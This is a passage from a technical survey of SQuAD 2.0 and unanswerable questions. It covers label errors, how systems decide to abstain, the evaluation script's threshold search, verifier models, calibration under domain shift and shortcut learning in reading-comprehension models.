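Yatskar found that 10.9% of the 230 questions had an answer in the passage, compared with 7% in the original sample. The two figures are compatible, since the original sample of 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. Rates of 7% to 11% would mean that roughly 420 to 650 questions in the development set are mislabelled, or 3.5% to 5.5% of the total. A system gets no credit for answering these questions correctly.

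Some questions are also wrongly marked as answerable. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) examined 50 SQuAD 2.0 questions that their detector had misclassified. The label was wrong for five of the 25 questions marked as answerable and three of the 25 marked as unanswerable. Three more of the answerable questions made sense only with the article's title, which the models had not received. A mislabelled question is more likely to be counted as a detector error, so these rates are much higher than those for the whole dataset.

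### How the systems of 2018 did

Rajpurkar and colleagues trained three existing systems on version 2.0: a BiDAF model with an added "no answer" option, and two versions of DocumentQA, the model from Clark and Gardner's work on multiple paragraphs. One version of DocumentQA used ELMo, a pretrained network that gives each word a vector reflecting its context, and the other did not. The table shows the systems' F1 scores, with results for automatically generated questions in the last two columns.

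| System | Version 1.1, test | Version 2.0, test | Version 2.0, development | Question moved to another paragraph | Question edited by rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF with "no answer" | 77.3 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 76.6 | 84.8 |
| DocumentQA | 81.0 | 62.3 | 64.8 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| DocumentQA with ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 83.0 | 89.6 |

The best system scored 85.8 on version 1.1 but 66.3 on version 2.0, where abstaining from every question would have scored 48.9. DocumentQA without ELMo beat BiDAF by 3.7 points on version 1.1 but by 0.2 on the version 2.0 test set. Evidently, systems that were better at finding spans were not much better at recognising when no span was right.

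The workers' plausible answers served as distractors for both these systems and people. When the systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question in the development set, their answer exactly matched the plausible answer in 49% to 55% of cases. When people made the same mistake, their answer matched it in 46% of cases.

Some types of unanswerable question were harder than others. Lee and colleagues found that DocumentQA with ELMo correctly abstained on 93.7% of the questions with an added or removed negation, but on only 58% to 65% of each other type. A probable reason is that words such as "not" and "never" are rare in answerable questions, so a model can recognize many of the negation questions from their wording alone. ALBERT, a much stronger model from 2019, got between 83.2% and 99.2% of each type right, and did worst on the "no information" type, where the passage lacks the answer.

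### Were human writers necessary?

Rajpurkar and colleagues also tested whether a program could have produced equally hard questions for less money, and the last two columns of the table give the results. One method, also from Clark and Gardner, pairs an existing question with a different paragraph from the same article that shares some words with the question. The other edits an existing question by fixed rules, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and other words with their antonyms. The systems were trained and tested separately on each kind, using the same articles and the same answerable development questions as for version 2.0.

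The moved questions and the rule-edited questions were both much easier than the ones workers wrote. The best system reached an F1 of 83.0 on the moved questions and 89.6 on the edited ones, compared with 67.6 on the workers' questions. The moved questions often had little to do with their new paragraph, and the rules made only a few kinds of change, which a system trained on thousands of examples can learn to recognise. The 89.6 is higher than the same system's 85.8 on version 1.1 because abstaining from an easy unanswerable question earns full marks.

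This comparison applies to two simple methods from 2017. The 2019 paper on question pairs later used the workers' own questions to train a network that turns an answerable question into an unanswerable one. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021), a survey, reports that a BERT-based system trained on the generated questions reached an F1 of 83 on SQuAD 2.0. *AGent* (2023) describes another automatic method, which uses six models to pick out the hardest of its questions. A hand check of 100 of its SQuAD questions, before that selection, found one that was answerable. That suggests a lower error rate than the 7% in SQuAD 2.0, though with samples of this size the difference could be chance.

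### Unanswerable questions from people who want to know

The workers wrote questions to mislead a reader. People looking for information usually aren't trying to mislead anyone, and their questions go unanswered for other reasons. QuAC's questioners did not see the text. Yatskar, who had helped create that dataset, found that 71% of its unanswerable questions asked for information that the text could well have contained but did not, compared with 16% in SQuAD 2.0. None of the 73 QuAC questions in the sample had a false premise.

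For *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) took 450 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and 350 from TyDi QA in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu. Annotators then searched the web to find out why each question had no answer in its Wikipedia article.

| Reason | Natural Questions | TyDi QA, range over five languages |
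|---|---|---|
| A simple fact that the article lacks | 25% | 50–74% |
| Needs a longer explanation | 20% | 0–11% |
| Needs several paragraphs or articles | 6% | 0–32% |
| Vague or ill-formed question | 38% | 2–14% |
| False premise | 3% | 0–6% |
| The article does contain the answer | 8% | 1–18% |

Most of these questions are reasonable. One person asked when the second season of a television series would come out on DVD, but the article didn't mention it. Another asked how many Indian states have an international border, but no single paragraph gives the number. Questions with false premises are rare. One example is a search for the 2008 Harry Potter film, when no Harry Potter film was released that year.

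Asai and Choi also measured how well models could tell answerable from unanswerable questions in each dataset. On SQuAD 2.0, a BERT model that received only the question was right 63.0% of the time, and a strong system that also had the passage reached 94.1%. The figures were 72.7% and 82.5% on Natural Questions, and 70.2% and 79.4% on TyDi QA. Always choosing the more common label would score 50.0% on SQuAD 2.0, 58.9% on Natural Questions and 58.2% on TyDi QA. The question alone therefore adds 12 to 14 points in all three datasets, so its wording helps predict answerability about as much in SQuAD 2.0 as in the other two. This weakens Asai and Choi's suggestion that SQuAD's low question-only figure reflects the workers' success in imitating answerable questions.

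In SQuAD 2.0, a system reads one short paragraph and can usually detect a name or date that a worker has altered. Natural questions are harder, partly because an article in Natural Questions has 131 paragraphs on average and partly because annotators disagree about the right label. Two annotators of Natural Questions agreed on whether a question was answerable only 78.9% of the time.

The plausible wrong answers that SQuAD's second requirement calls for also occur in real searches, where nobody has written them in deliberately. When a system was asked who sang "Angel of My Life", the search returned an article about a different song, "My Life" by Billy Joel, and the system answered "Billy Joel" with high confidence.

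### Whether the skill carries over

Learning to abstain on SQuAD 2.0 does not by itself teach a model to abstain elsewhere. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested a BERT-large model on 734 simple questions about single sentences from a collection of described events. Some of the unanswerable questions had a competing phrase of the right type in the sentence. For example, "Where is the loss?" went with a sentence about a woman who went to Mexico after losing her seat in an election. For others there was no such phrase, as with "When was the arrest?" and a sentence that mentions no time at all. These are the F1 scores, which for unanswerable questions are simply the percentage of correct abstentions:

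| Questions | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on MNLI, then SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 development set | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| Event questions with an answer | 62.4 | 71.7 |
| Unanswerable, with a competing phrase | 20.8 | 46.4 |
| Unanswerable, without one | 28.5 | 75.6 |

The model trained only on SQuAD 2.0 gave an answer to more than 70% of the questions for which the sentence contained no phrase of the right type. The plausible-answer requirement may be partly responsible, since it leaves few training examples that lack such a phrase. The odd wording of the questions probably also contributed, since the model also did poorly on the questions that had an answer. Training first on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, helped most on questions with no competing phrase.

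Training on the unanswerable questions does little harm to a model's ability to answer. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained BERT, RoBERTa (a more thoroughly trained BERT) and SpanBERT on each version of SQuAD and tested them on answerable questions from five other datasets. When forced to answer, the version 2.0 models had an average F1 of 53.7, compared with 54.5 for the version 1.1 models. On SQuAD's own answerable questions, BERT trained on version 2.0 scored 88.5 when forced to answer but 78.4 when free to abstain, because it abstained on some questions that had answers.

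More recent studies train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a generative model's internal vectors as input and predicts whether the question is answerable. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained probes on SQuAD 2.0 questions given to Google's Gemma 2. The probes correctly classified 85% to 90% of other SQuAD questions. They also did well on equations with an unknown variable if they used a late layer of the network, but did badly on questions about the age of a person who might or might not be famous.

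Some of the poor transfer is due to the probe. Lavi and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a simpler method that subtracts the average vector of answerable questions from that of unanswerable ones and measures how far a new question lies in that direction. The share of unanswerable questions that the classifier caught fell by an average of 30.2% on question sets other than the one used for training, compared with 7.4% for the simpler method. All four sets in this test supply a passage. A direction derived from SQuAD 2.0 did less well on forum questions with false assumptions and no passage, with an F1 of 61.9 even after the group adjusted the cut-off for those questions.

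In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in six newer open models. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random unanswerable question a higher score than a random answerable one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes transferred in both directions between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, whose questions require several paragraphs, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.90. Between SQuAD 2.0 and maths problems that lack a necessary quantity, AUROCs at the same layers ranged from 0.38, which is below chance, to 0.94.

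## How a system decides to abstain and how abstaining is scored

A system abstains on a SQuAD 2.0 question by returning an empty string. On an unanswerable question, the empty string scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, for both EM and F1. On an answerable question, the empty string scores 0, the same as a span that shares no word with any reference answer.

The total score is therefore a weighted average of the scores on the two groups of questions:

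total = (answerable questions × their score + unanswerable questions × their score) / all questions

A program that always abstains scores 0 on answerable questions and 100 on unanswerable ones. Its overall score is 48.9 on the test set, where 4,332 of 8,862 questions are unanswerable, and 50.1 on the development set, where 5,945 of 11,873 are. A system that never abstains can score at most 51.1 on the test set and 49.9 on the development set, even if it finds every span. With a more realistic F1 of 90 on the answerable development questions, it would score 44.9 overall, which is lower than the score for always abstaining.

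A wrong span and an abstention both score 0 on an answerable question, so a system loses nothing by guessing between two spans. It should abstain only because the question may have no answer. Suppose p is the probability that the question is unanswerable and f is the span's expected F1 if there is an answer. Returning the span scores (1 − p) × f on average, and abstaining scores p. With p = 0.4 and f = 0.9, the span scores 0.54 and abstaining scores 0.40, so the system should return the span. If f is only 0.5, the span scores 0.30 and the system should abstain. SQuAD doesn't penalize a wrong answer more than a wrong abstention, although a wrong answer to a medical question may do much more harm than no answer.

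### BERT's null score

BERT needs no extra layer to abstain. During training, the correct start and end for an unanswerable question are both the [CLS] token. For a new question, the start logit and the end logit at [CLS] add up to the *null score*. Google's *Run BERT on SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0* (2018), the program that also cuts passages into windows, compares this with the total of the best span:

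difference = null score − best span score

The program returns an empty string if the null score minus the best span's score is greater than a threshold, which is 0 by default. If the null score is 3.0 and the best span's score is 4.5, the difference is −1.5 and the program returns the span. With a threshold of −2, it would abstain. The formula published with BERT adds its threshold to the null score, so an equivalent threshold has the opposite sign.

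For a single window, exp(difference) is the probability of "no answer" divided by the probability of the span, because the null score and the span score go through the same two softmax functions. A difference of −1.5 means the span is about 4.5 times as probable as no answer. With a threshold of −2, the system returns the span only if it is at least 7.4 times as probable as no answer.

Google's instructions for BERT, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), give typical thresholds between −1 and −5, so a model whose threshold is left at 0 answers too often. Rajpurkar and colleagues also found that a tuned threshold did slightly better than choosing the most probable option. They suggest this may be because the training and development sets contain different shares of unanswerable questions.

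That explanation covers only part of the shift. The odds of a question being unanswerable double between the two sets, from about 1:2 to 1:1. If a model's probabilities were exactly right for the training mix, lowering the threshold by ln 2, or about 0.7, would correct for this. Typical thresholds are further from 0 than that, so BERT probably also gives its best spans too much probability.

The rule worked well despite its simplicity. Google's BERT reached an F1 of 83.1 on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard in November 2018, about five points above the best system that did not use BERT.

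### Combining several windows

A passage split into several windows has several null scores, one for each window, and Google's program uses the lowest. Suppose three windows have null scores of 6.0, 1.5 and 5.0, and the best span across all three has a total of 7.5. The difference is 1.5 − 7.5 = −6.0, so the program returns the span even with a threshold of −5.

The program uses the lowest null score because most windows of a long passage don't contain the answer, even when the question has one. A high null score is correct for such a window, but it doesn't show whether the answer is elsewhere in the passage. The program should abstain only if every window seems to lack an answer. If it used the highest null score instead, the difference would be 6.0 − 7.5 = −1.5, and a threshold of −2 would make it abstain because of a window that may be about something else.

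A weakness of this rule is that one misleading window can outweigh all the others. The lowest null score and the best span can also come from different windows. If the span with 7.5 is in the first window, that window's own difference is only −1.5, but the program still uses −6.0. The combined difference no longer corresponds to a ratio of two probabilities, because logits from different windows have no common baseline. Few SQuAD passages are long enough to be affected, so the total score changes little.

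### Searching for the best threshold

The official script can search for the best threshold if a developer supplies a second file with a no-answer score for each question. In Hugging Face's copy of the script, the search starts from a system that abstains on every question, which scores one point for each unanswerable question. It then goes through the questions from the lowest no-answer score to the highest, switching them one at a time from abstaining to the system's predicted answer. Answering an answerable question adds the F1 of the predicted span, while answering an unanswerable one subtracts one point.

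Here is the search run on five questions, each with a predicted span. The total starts at 2 because two of the questions are unanswerable.

| No-answer score | Question | F1 of the span | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | answerable | 1.0 | +1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.20 | unanswerable | 0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | answerable | 0.8 | +0.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.55 | answerable | 0.5 | +0.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.90 | unanswerable | 0 | −1.0 | 2.3 |

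The highest total is 3.3 out of 5, so the script reports a best F1 of 66.0 at a threshold of 0.55. The system abstains only if the no-answer score is greater than the threshold, so it answers the fourth question and abstains on the fifth. It still gets the second question wrong, because any threshold low enough to make it abstain there would also make it abstain on the two answerable questions below it in the table.

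The script searches separately for the best EM. If the two partly correct spans have an EM of 0, the best EM is 60.0, at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 40.0 at 0.55. The reported "best_exact" and "best_f1" can therefore come from different thresholds, and a developer who quotes both as one result overstates the system's performance.

### Misreading the script's output

More seriously, the script chooses the threshold for "best_f1" on the same questions it scores, so "best_f1" is the score the system would have had if its developer had known the best threshold in advance. A fair test needs a threshold chosen on other questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose theirs on the development set and used it unchanged on the test set. With 11,873 questions and only one number to tune, "best_f1" is probably slightly too high, but the error can be larger on a test of a few hundred questions.

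Ties can also inflate it. If a system gives many questions the same no-answer score, the search may stop in the middle of the group, although no threshold can separate those questions. This rarely happens with BERT's scores, but it can with a system that outputs only 0 or 1.

The evaluation script's threshold option is meant for probabilities, which are never greater than 1, so its default of 1.0 leaves all predictions unchanged. Google's BERT program instead writes the differences between logits to its file, and these can be greater than 1. This does no harm when both programs use their default settings, because Google's program has already returned an empty string wherever the difference is above 0. But the main "exact" and "f1" scores are then the results for a threshold of 0. To get the tuned result, a developer has to run the predictions again with the new threshold.

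Those empty strings also prevent the search from finding a better threshold above 0, because questions with a difference above 0 have no spans to score. To search the full range, a developer first has to set the threshold in Google's program very high so that it returns a span for every question. The script's default threshold of 1.0 would then change the main scores, since the script would count every question with a difference above 1 as an abstention.

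If no threshold beats abstaining on every question, the script reports a best threshold of 0. This is a reasonable way to represent "always abstain" when the scores are probabilities, but when they are logit differences, a system using a threshold of 0 answers many questions.

The script normalises a prediction before comparing it with the empty string. A prediction of "the" or a lone full stop becomes an empty string, so on an unanswerable question it counts as abstaining and gets full marks. The threshold search checks the original text instead, so there the same prediction loses a point like any other answer to an unanswerable question. A system that writes "no answer" in words gets 0 on these questions, which matters mainly for generative models.

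### Separate scores for the two groups

The script also reports EM and F1 separately for the answerable questions ("HasAns") and the unanswerable ones ("NoAns"). For unanswerable questions, the two scores are always equal because there is no partial credit.

A system loses points on answerable questions both for marking the wrong span and for abstaining, so the score combines two kinds of error. A developer can also move the abstention threshold to raise the score on answerable questions at the expense of the score on unanswerable ones, or the reverse. A higher score on unanswerable questions therefore doesn't by itself show that a system has become better at recognising them.

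The script computes a precision-recall curve to show results for all thresholds. As in the threshold search, the system answers the questions in order of their no-answer scores. After each one, precision is the points earned on answerable questions divided by the number of questions answered so far. Recall is the same points divided by the number of answerable questions in the whole set. These differ from the precision and recall used in F1, which compare the words of the predicted and reference answers.

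In the five-question example, precision is 1.0 and recall is 0.33 after the first question. After the fourth, the system has earned 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 points, so precision is 2.3 / 4 = 0.575 and recall is 2.3 / 3 = 0.77. The script summarises the curve as *average precision*, which multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that point and sums the results. In this example, average precision is 58.9 out of 100.

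The script then repeats the calculation as if every span on an answerable question were perfect. This "oracle" version gives 80.6 in the example. It depends only on how well the no-answer scores separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones, so it is the better figure for comparing systems on that ability. Neither version requires the developer to choose a threshold.

### Checking the answer with a second model

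The null score shows how "no answer" compares with the best span, but the model does not then check whether that span answers the question. Some systems add a separate component for this decision. *Stochastic Answer Networks for SQuAD 2.0* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) adds a classifier that predicts whether the question is answerable and trains it together with the span detector. *Read + Verify* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2018) adds a *verifier*, a second model that checks the answer after the first model has chosen it.

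The verifier takes the question, the proposed answer and the sentence containing that answer, and outputs a probability that the question has no answer. Hu and colleagues used a single sentence because the conflict is usually between a few words, such as "decline" and "spread" in the rainforest example. The system averages the verifier's probability with the reader's no-answer probability and abstains if the result exceeds a threshold tuned on the development set.

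In Hu and colleagues' reader, "no answer" and all the spans share one softmax, so too much confidence in a span lowers the no-answer probability. They added a loss that trains the no-answer score by itself. A second added loss trains the reader to find a span for every question, using the crowdworkers' plausible answers as targets for unanswerable ones, so that the verifier always has a span to check. Together, the two losses raised the reader's F1 on the development set from 67.5 to 69.1, but the span loss alone lowered it to 66.1.

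The best verifier combined OpenAI's first GPT model with a network that compares the question and the sentence word by word. It raised F1 from 69.1 to 71.5, and from 73.7 to 74.8 when the reader also used ELMo. These are the outcomes for the stronger reader on the development set:

| Outcome | Reader alone | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct answer | 31.2% | 32.5% |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 5.5% | 6.5% |
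| Answerable, abstained | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| Unanswerable, gave an answer | 9.9% | 10.3% |

The verifier mostly prevented needless abstentions, although one would expect it to catch unsupported answers. The system did slightly worse on unanswerable questions with the verifier than without it. Hu and colleagues retuned the threshold after adding the verifier, which may explain part of this pattern. Even with the verifier, the system misjudged whether the question was answerable in 21.2% of cases and marked a wrong span in only 6.5%. They conclude that the main difficulty was recognising unanswerable questions.

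They also examined 50 unanswerable questions that the system got wrong. None relied on an added or removed negation, the type that DocumentQA also handled best. Impossible conditions made up 14% of these errors, compared with 4% of the original sample by Rajpurkar and colleagues.

### Retro-Reader and the shrinking gain

*Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhang, Yang and Zhao, 2020) applied the idea to stronger encoders. Its Retro-Reader has two separately trained copies of the encoder. The "sketchy" reader only classifies the question as answerable or not. The "intensive" reader finds a span and computes a null score, and also learns to classify answerability. The system subtracts the sketchy reader's answerable logit from its no-answer logit, averages the result with the intensive reader's null-score difference, and abstains if the average is above a threshold. The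 paper's text states the threshold rule backwards, but its worked example has the right direction.

In that example, the passage describes Southern California as the third most populated megalopolis in the United States, after the Great Lakes and Northeastern ones. The question asks for the second and third most populated *after* Southern California. ALBERT with an ordinary threshold named the two larger regions. Retro-Reader had a no-answer score of 1.73 and a span score of 0.03. The difference of 1.70 was above the threshold of −0.98, so it abstained.

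The parts of Retro-Reader contributed as follows on the development set:

| System | EM | F1 | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.8 | 81.7 | 80.3 | 83.0 |
| BERT with sketchy reader | 79.1 | 82.1 | 79.4 | 84.8 |
| BERT, full Retro-Reader | 79.6 | 82.5 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| ALBERT | 87.0 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 91.4 |
| ALBERT with sketchy reader | 87.4 | 90.6 | 88.7 | 92.4 |
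| ALBERT, full Retro-Reader | 87.8 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 92.4 |

With BERT, the score rises only on unanswerable questions and falls on answerable ones. A change of threshold alone can't explain the gain with ALBERT, because scores on both kinds of question rise.

Two encoders also require twice as much computation as one, and averaging two models usually improves results whatever they are trained to do. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a pair of ordinary ALBERT models, which reached an EM of 87.6 and an F1 of 90.6. Retro-Reader scores 0.2 points higher in EM, or about 24 questions, and 0.3 points higher in F1. Most of its advantage over a single ALBERT may thus come from having a second model rather than from training the two for different tasks.

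The two studies together suggest that verifiers add less as readers improve:

| Reader | F1 alone | F1 with verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocumentQA | 64.8 | 69.2 | 4.4 |
| DocumentQA with ELMo | 67.6 | 70.7 | 3.1 |
| Hu and colleagues' reader | 69.1 | 71.5 | 2.4 |
| The same with ELMo | 73.7 | 74.8 | 1.1 |
| BERT | 81.7 | 82.5 | 0.8 |
| ALBERT | 90.2 | 90.9 | 0.7 |
| ELECTRA | 90.6 | 91.3 | 0.7 |

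The first four rows use Hu and colleagues' verifier and the last three use Retro-Reader, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The gain is also less disappointing as a share of the remaining errors. Retro-Reader closed about 7% of ALBERT's gap to a perfect F1 score, compared with about 12% for the verifier on DocumentQA. Still, replacing BERT with ALBERT raised F1 by 8.5 points, about ten times as much as adding Retro-Reader to either. Many of the high entries on Stanford's leaderboard have "verifier" in their names, but tenths of a point decide the rankings there, so a verifier can be worth adding even for a small gain.

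### Confidence on unfamiliar text

A threshold tuned on SQuAD is right only for questions like SQuAD's, and a change in the share of unanswerable questions can be enough to make it wrong. If one question in ten is unanswerable instead of one in two, the odds that a question is unanswerable fall from 1:1 to 1:9, and the threshold should rise by ln 9, or about 2.2, if the scores are otherwise accurate. A system that keeps the old threshold will abstain too often.

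New kinds of text can also distort the scores themselves. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested this with a BERT-base model trained on SQuAD 1.1. They gave it an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets. All the questions had answers, so the model had to abstain when it was likely to be wrong rather than when a question was unanswerable. They used the probability of the model's best span as its confidence.

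The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions exactly right, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets. Its confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but it fell by less than its accuracy did. Answers with a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. *Calibrated* probabilities match the share of answers that are right, so the model was underconfident on familiar text and overconfident on unfamiliar text. When the two are mixed, a single threshold accepts too many wrong answers to the unfamiliar questions.

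Some of this overconfidence is due to scoring. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident "errors" on the TriviaQA dataset and found that 62% were valid alternative answers or slightly different spans that EM had rejected. In a similar sample from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the share was 34%.

To correct the confidence, the group trained a *calibrator*, a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It uses only the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. The measure of success was the share of questions that the system could answer while staying 80% accurate:

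| Source of confidence | Questions answered at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probability of the best span | 48.2% |
| The same, with the model also trained on 2,000 questions from another dataset | 51.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.9% |

The other dataset was never the one used in the test, so the calibrator learned something general about unfamiliar text. It helped most when the two datasets were similar, such as TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use snippets from the web, but it still closed less than a third of the gap between the raw probability and perfect knowledge.

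Kamath and colleagues got almost the same results when they replaced the reader with one trained on SQuAD 2.0, so training on unanswerable questions did not solve the problem. They also used the confidence scores to recognise SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, but the calibrator reached an EM of only 54.0 and the plain probability 53.1, a few points better than always abstaining. A reader trained without unanswerable questions can assign high confidence to a plausible answer.

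These experiments measured confidence in a span, not the null score. Less direct evidence supports the same conclusion for the null score. Sulem and colleagues found that a system trained on SQuAD 2.0 performed considerably worse on other kinds of questions, though a new threshold might have recovered part of that loss.

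## How systems can answer without understanding the passage

A *shortcut* is a pattern in the data that lets a system answer correctly without the understanding a test is meant to measure. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers looked for shortcuts in SQuAD, mostly by hiding or changing part of the input and checking whether the answers changed. Nearly all of their results are for systems that mark spans, and many are for systems older than BERT.

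### Answer types and nearby question words

One SQuAD question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage first mentions building work on many palaces and churches, then lists examples with dates in brackets. A careful reader connects the two sentences, but a program can find the answer without doing so by picking a date close to the question's important words. The list has only three date ranges, and only 1688–1692 is right next to the church's name.

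Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, built a model that could do little more than match the expected answer type and look for question words nearby. It takes the expected type from the question word, or from the first noun phrase after "what" or "which". It compares this type with every span of up to ten words, using averaged word vectors for the span and for the five words on each side. It then adds a score based on how many question words appear within 5, 10 and 20 words of the span. Averaging discards most of the word order, so the model has almost no information about grammar. Its F1 on the development set was 56.2, compared with 51.0 for the 2016 logistic regression, which used 180 million features. The best systems of the time scored about 20 points higher.

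Their second model, FastQA, processes the passage in order with an LSTM. Its F1 was 58.2 when it had no information about which passage words also occur in the question. Adding one number to each passage word, 1 if the word occurs in the question and 0 if it doesn't, raised F1 to 71.8. With a few more features, FastQA reached 77.1 on the hidden test set, close to the 77.3 of BiDAF, which matches passage and question in a much more elaborate way. A larger FastQA with a matching layer of this kind reached 78.9, but Weissenborn and colleagues found no kind of question on which it was systematically better than the smaller model.

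An LSTM can learn more than the simple rule, so these scores don't show that FastQA follows it. The group therefore examined individual answers by hand. The rule accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 wrong ones. The wrong answers are better evidence, because a careful reader would also give most of the correct ones. One question asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature, and the passage gives the dates of the record high and the record low in the same sentence. FastQA got it wrong, and the rule can't distinguish the two dates. However, the group that judged these 105 answers had also proposed the rule.

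### Hiding part of the input

If the answer type does much of the work, a model should often succeed with only the beginning of the question. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, tried this with BiDAF on the development set of version 1.1:

| Words of the question given to BiDAF | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 7.0 | 14.9 |
| First two | 14.0 | 25.0 |
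| First four | 30.7 | 44.6 |
| All | 67.9 | 77.2 |

With two words of the question, BiDAF reached an F1 of at least 0.5 on 22.4% of the questions. For "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?", the word "When" was enough, because the passage contained only one date. The result for four words is harder to interpret because they often include a name or another specific word, which gives the model more information than the answer type.

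In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested QANet, then among the best systems on SQuAD, without the question or without the passage. To remove the question, they gave each passage a randomly chosen question but kept the original answer. To remove the passage, they scattered the answers to the relevant questions among random words, so that the model still had a span to select. QANet had an F1 of 79.1 with the full input, 14.8 without the question and 4.0 without the passage.

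Other datasets did much worse on this test. In Who-did-What, a collection of news articles with a name blanked out, a model that wasn't given the question got 52.2% right, compared with 67.0% for the full model. On the Children's Book Test, one model was better at restoring missing verbs and prepositions without the story than with it. SQuAD's results on this test support Kaushik and Lipton's description of it as unusually carefully designed.

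However, this test can only detect shortcuts that work with the question or the passage alone. The rule that Weissenborn and colleagues described needs the question for the answer type and the passage for the nearby words, so a model that followed it perfectly would also fail if either were missing.

### Questions that need only one sentence

Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, examined 50 random development questions and judged 49 of them answerable. Of these, 45 (92%) needed only one sentence of the passage, three needed two and one needed more. The 92% is often quoted as a fact about the whole dataset, although it comes from this sample, and it is consistent with the hand labels from 2016 and 2020.

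The group then trained DCN+, a strong system at the time, on only the sentence containing the answer. Its F1 was 85.1, compared with 83.1 with whole passages. The gain of only two points suggests that DCN+ already found the right sentence most of the time. In a more realistic test, a separate network selected as few sentences as it could and passed them to a simpler reader. That reader scored 79.8, compared with 79.9 with the full passage, and ran 3.6 times as fast.

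People also answer most of these questions from one sentence, so a question isn't flawed just because one sentence is enough. But if a system can find that sentence by counting words, it has a shortcut. Sugawara and colleagues counted how many of the question's words occur in each sentence, after reducing words to their stems and ignoring common ones such as "the". For 76.3% of the questions, the sentence with the most matches contained the answer. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest.

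They also separated out a "hard" subset of questions on which BiDAF scored nothing with only two words of the question and whose answer was not in the best-matching sentence. This subset makes up 15.7% of the development set, and BiDAF's F1 on it was 45.2. Part of this drop comes from selecting questions that the same model had already failed in an easier form. However, hand labels for 30 questions from each group support the division. Among the questions with several possible answers and no ambiguity, matching words was enough for 13 of 22 easy ones but only 5 of 23 hard ones.

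According to the same labels, answer type alone is enough to answer only a minority of the questions. Seven of the 30 easy questions and three of the 30 hard ones had a single candidate of the right type. For the rest, a system has to use something besides the type, even if that is only the nearest matching words.

### Answer position, a shortcut that BERT did not take

A given model may not use a shortcut even if it would work on many questions. One possible shortcut is to favour the first sentence of the passage, which contains 28,263 of the 87,599 answers in the training set and a similar share in the development set. Passages have about five sentences on average, so a model could gain a little this way.

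Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, made this pattern as strong as possible by training BERT-base only on questions with answers in the first sentence. These are the F1 scores on the development set:

| Training of BERT | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-sentence answers only | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| The same, with a correction for position | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
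| Full training set | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.6 |

Training on a random sample of the same number of questions gave an overall F1 of 85.1, so the answer positions, not the smaller training set, caused the drop to 37.5. Under the same conditions, BiDAF fell to 27.9 and XLNet to 45.3.

The correction adds a term to each token's score during training. The term depends on how often answers occur in the sentence containing the token, and the model learns how much weight to give it. Since the term already favours the first sentence, the model gains little by learning to favour it too. The model answers new questions without the term. Shuffling the sentences of the training passages worked about equally well, with an F1 of 81.9, but it breaks the links between pronouns and the sentences before them.

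The last row of the table matters most for ordinary SQuAD scores. BERT trained on the full dataset did equally well wherever the answer was, and the correction changed its F1 by no more than about 0.2 points. Position bias is therefore a danger when training a model on a skewed collection, but it explains almost none of BERT's usual score. Ko and colleagues could establish this because they compared models that differed only in their training data. Studies that count how many questions a rule could solve can't support that conclusion.

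### Questions cut to a word or two

Another way to find out what a trained model uses is to remove words from the question until the answer changes. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, did this with DrQA, an LSTM-based reader that predicts where the answer starts and ends. Their program estimates how much each word contributes to the probability of the model's answer, deletes the least important one, and repeats this as long as the model still returns exactly the same span. It tries several orders of deletion in parallel to find the shortest question that still produces that span.

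Removing words shortened the questions from about 12 words to 2.3 on average. When only "did" remained of "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", DrQA still answered "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

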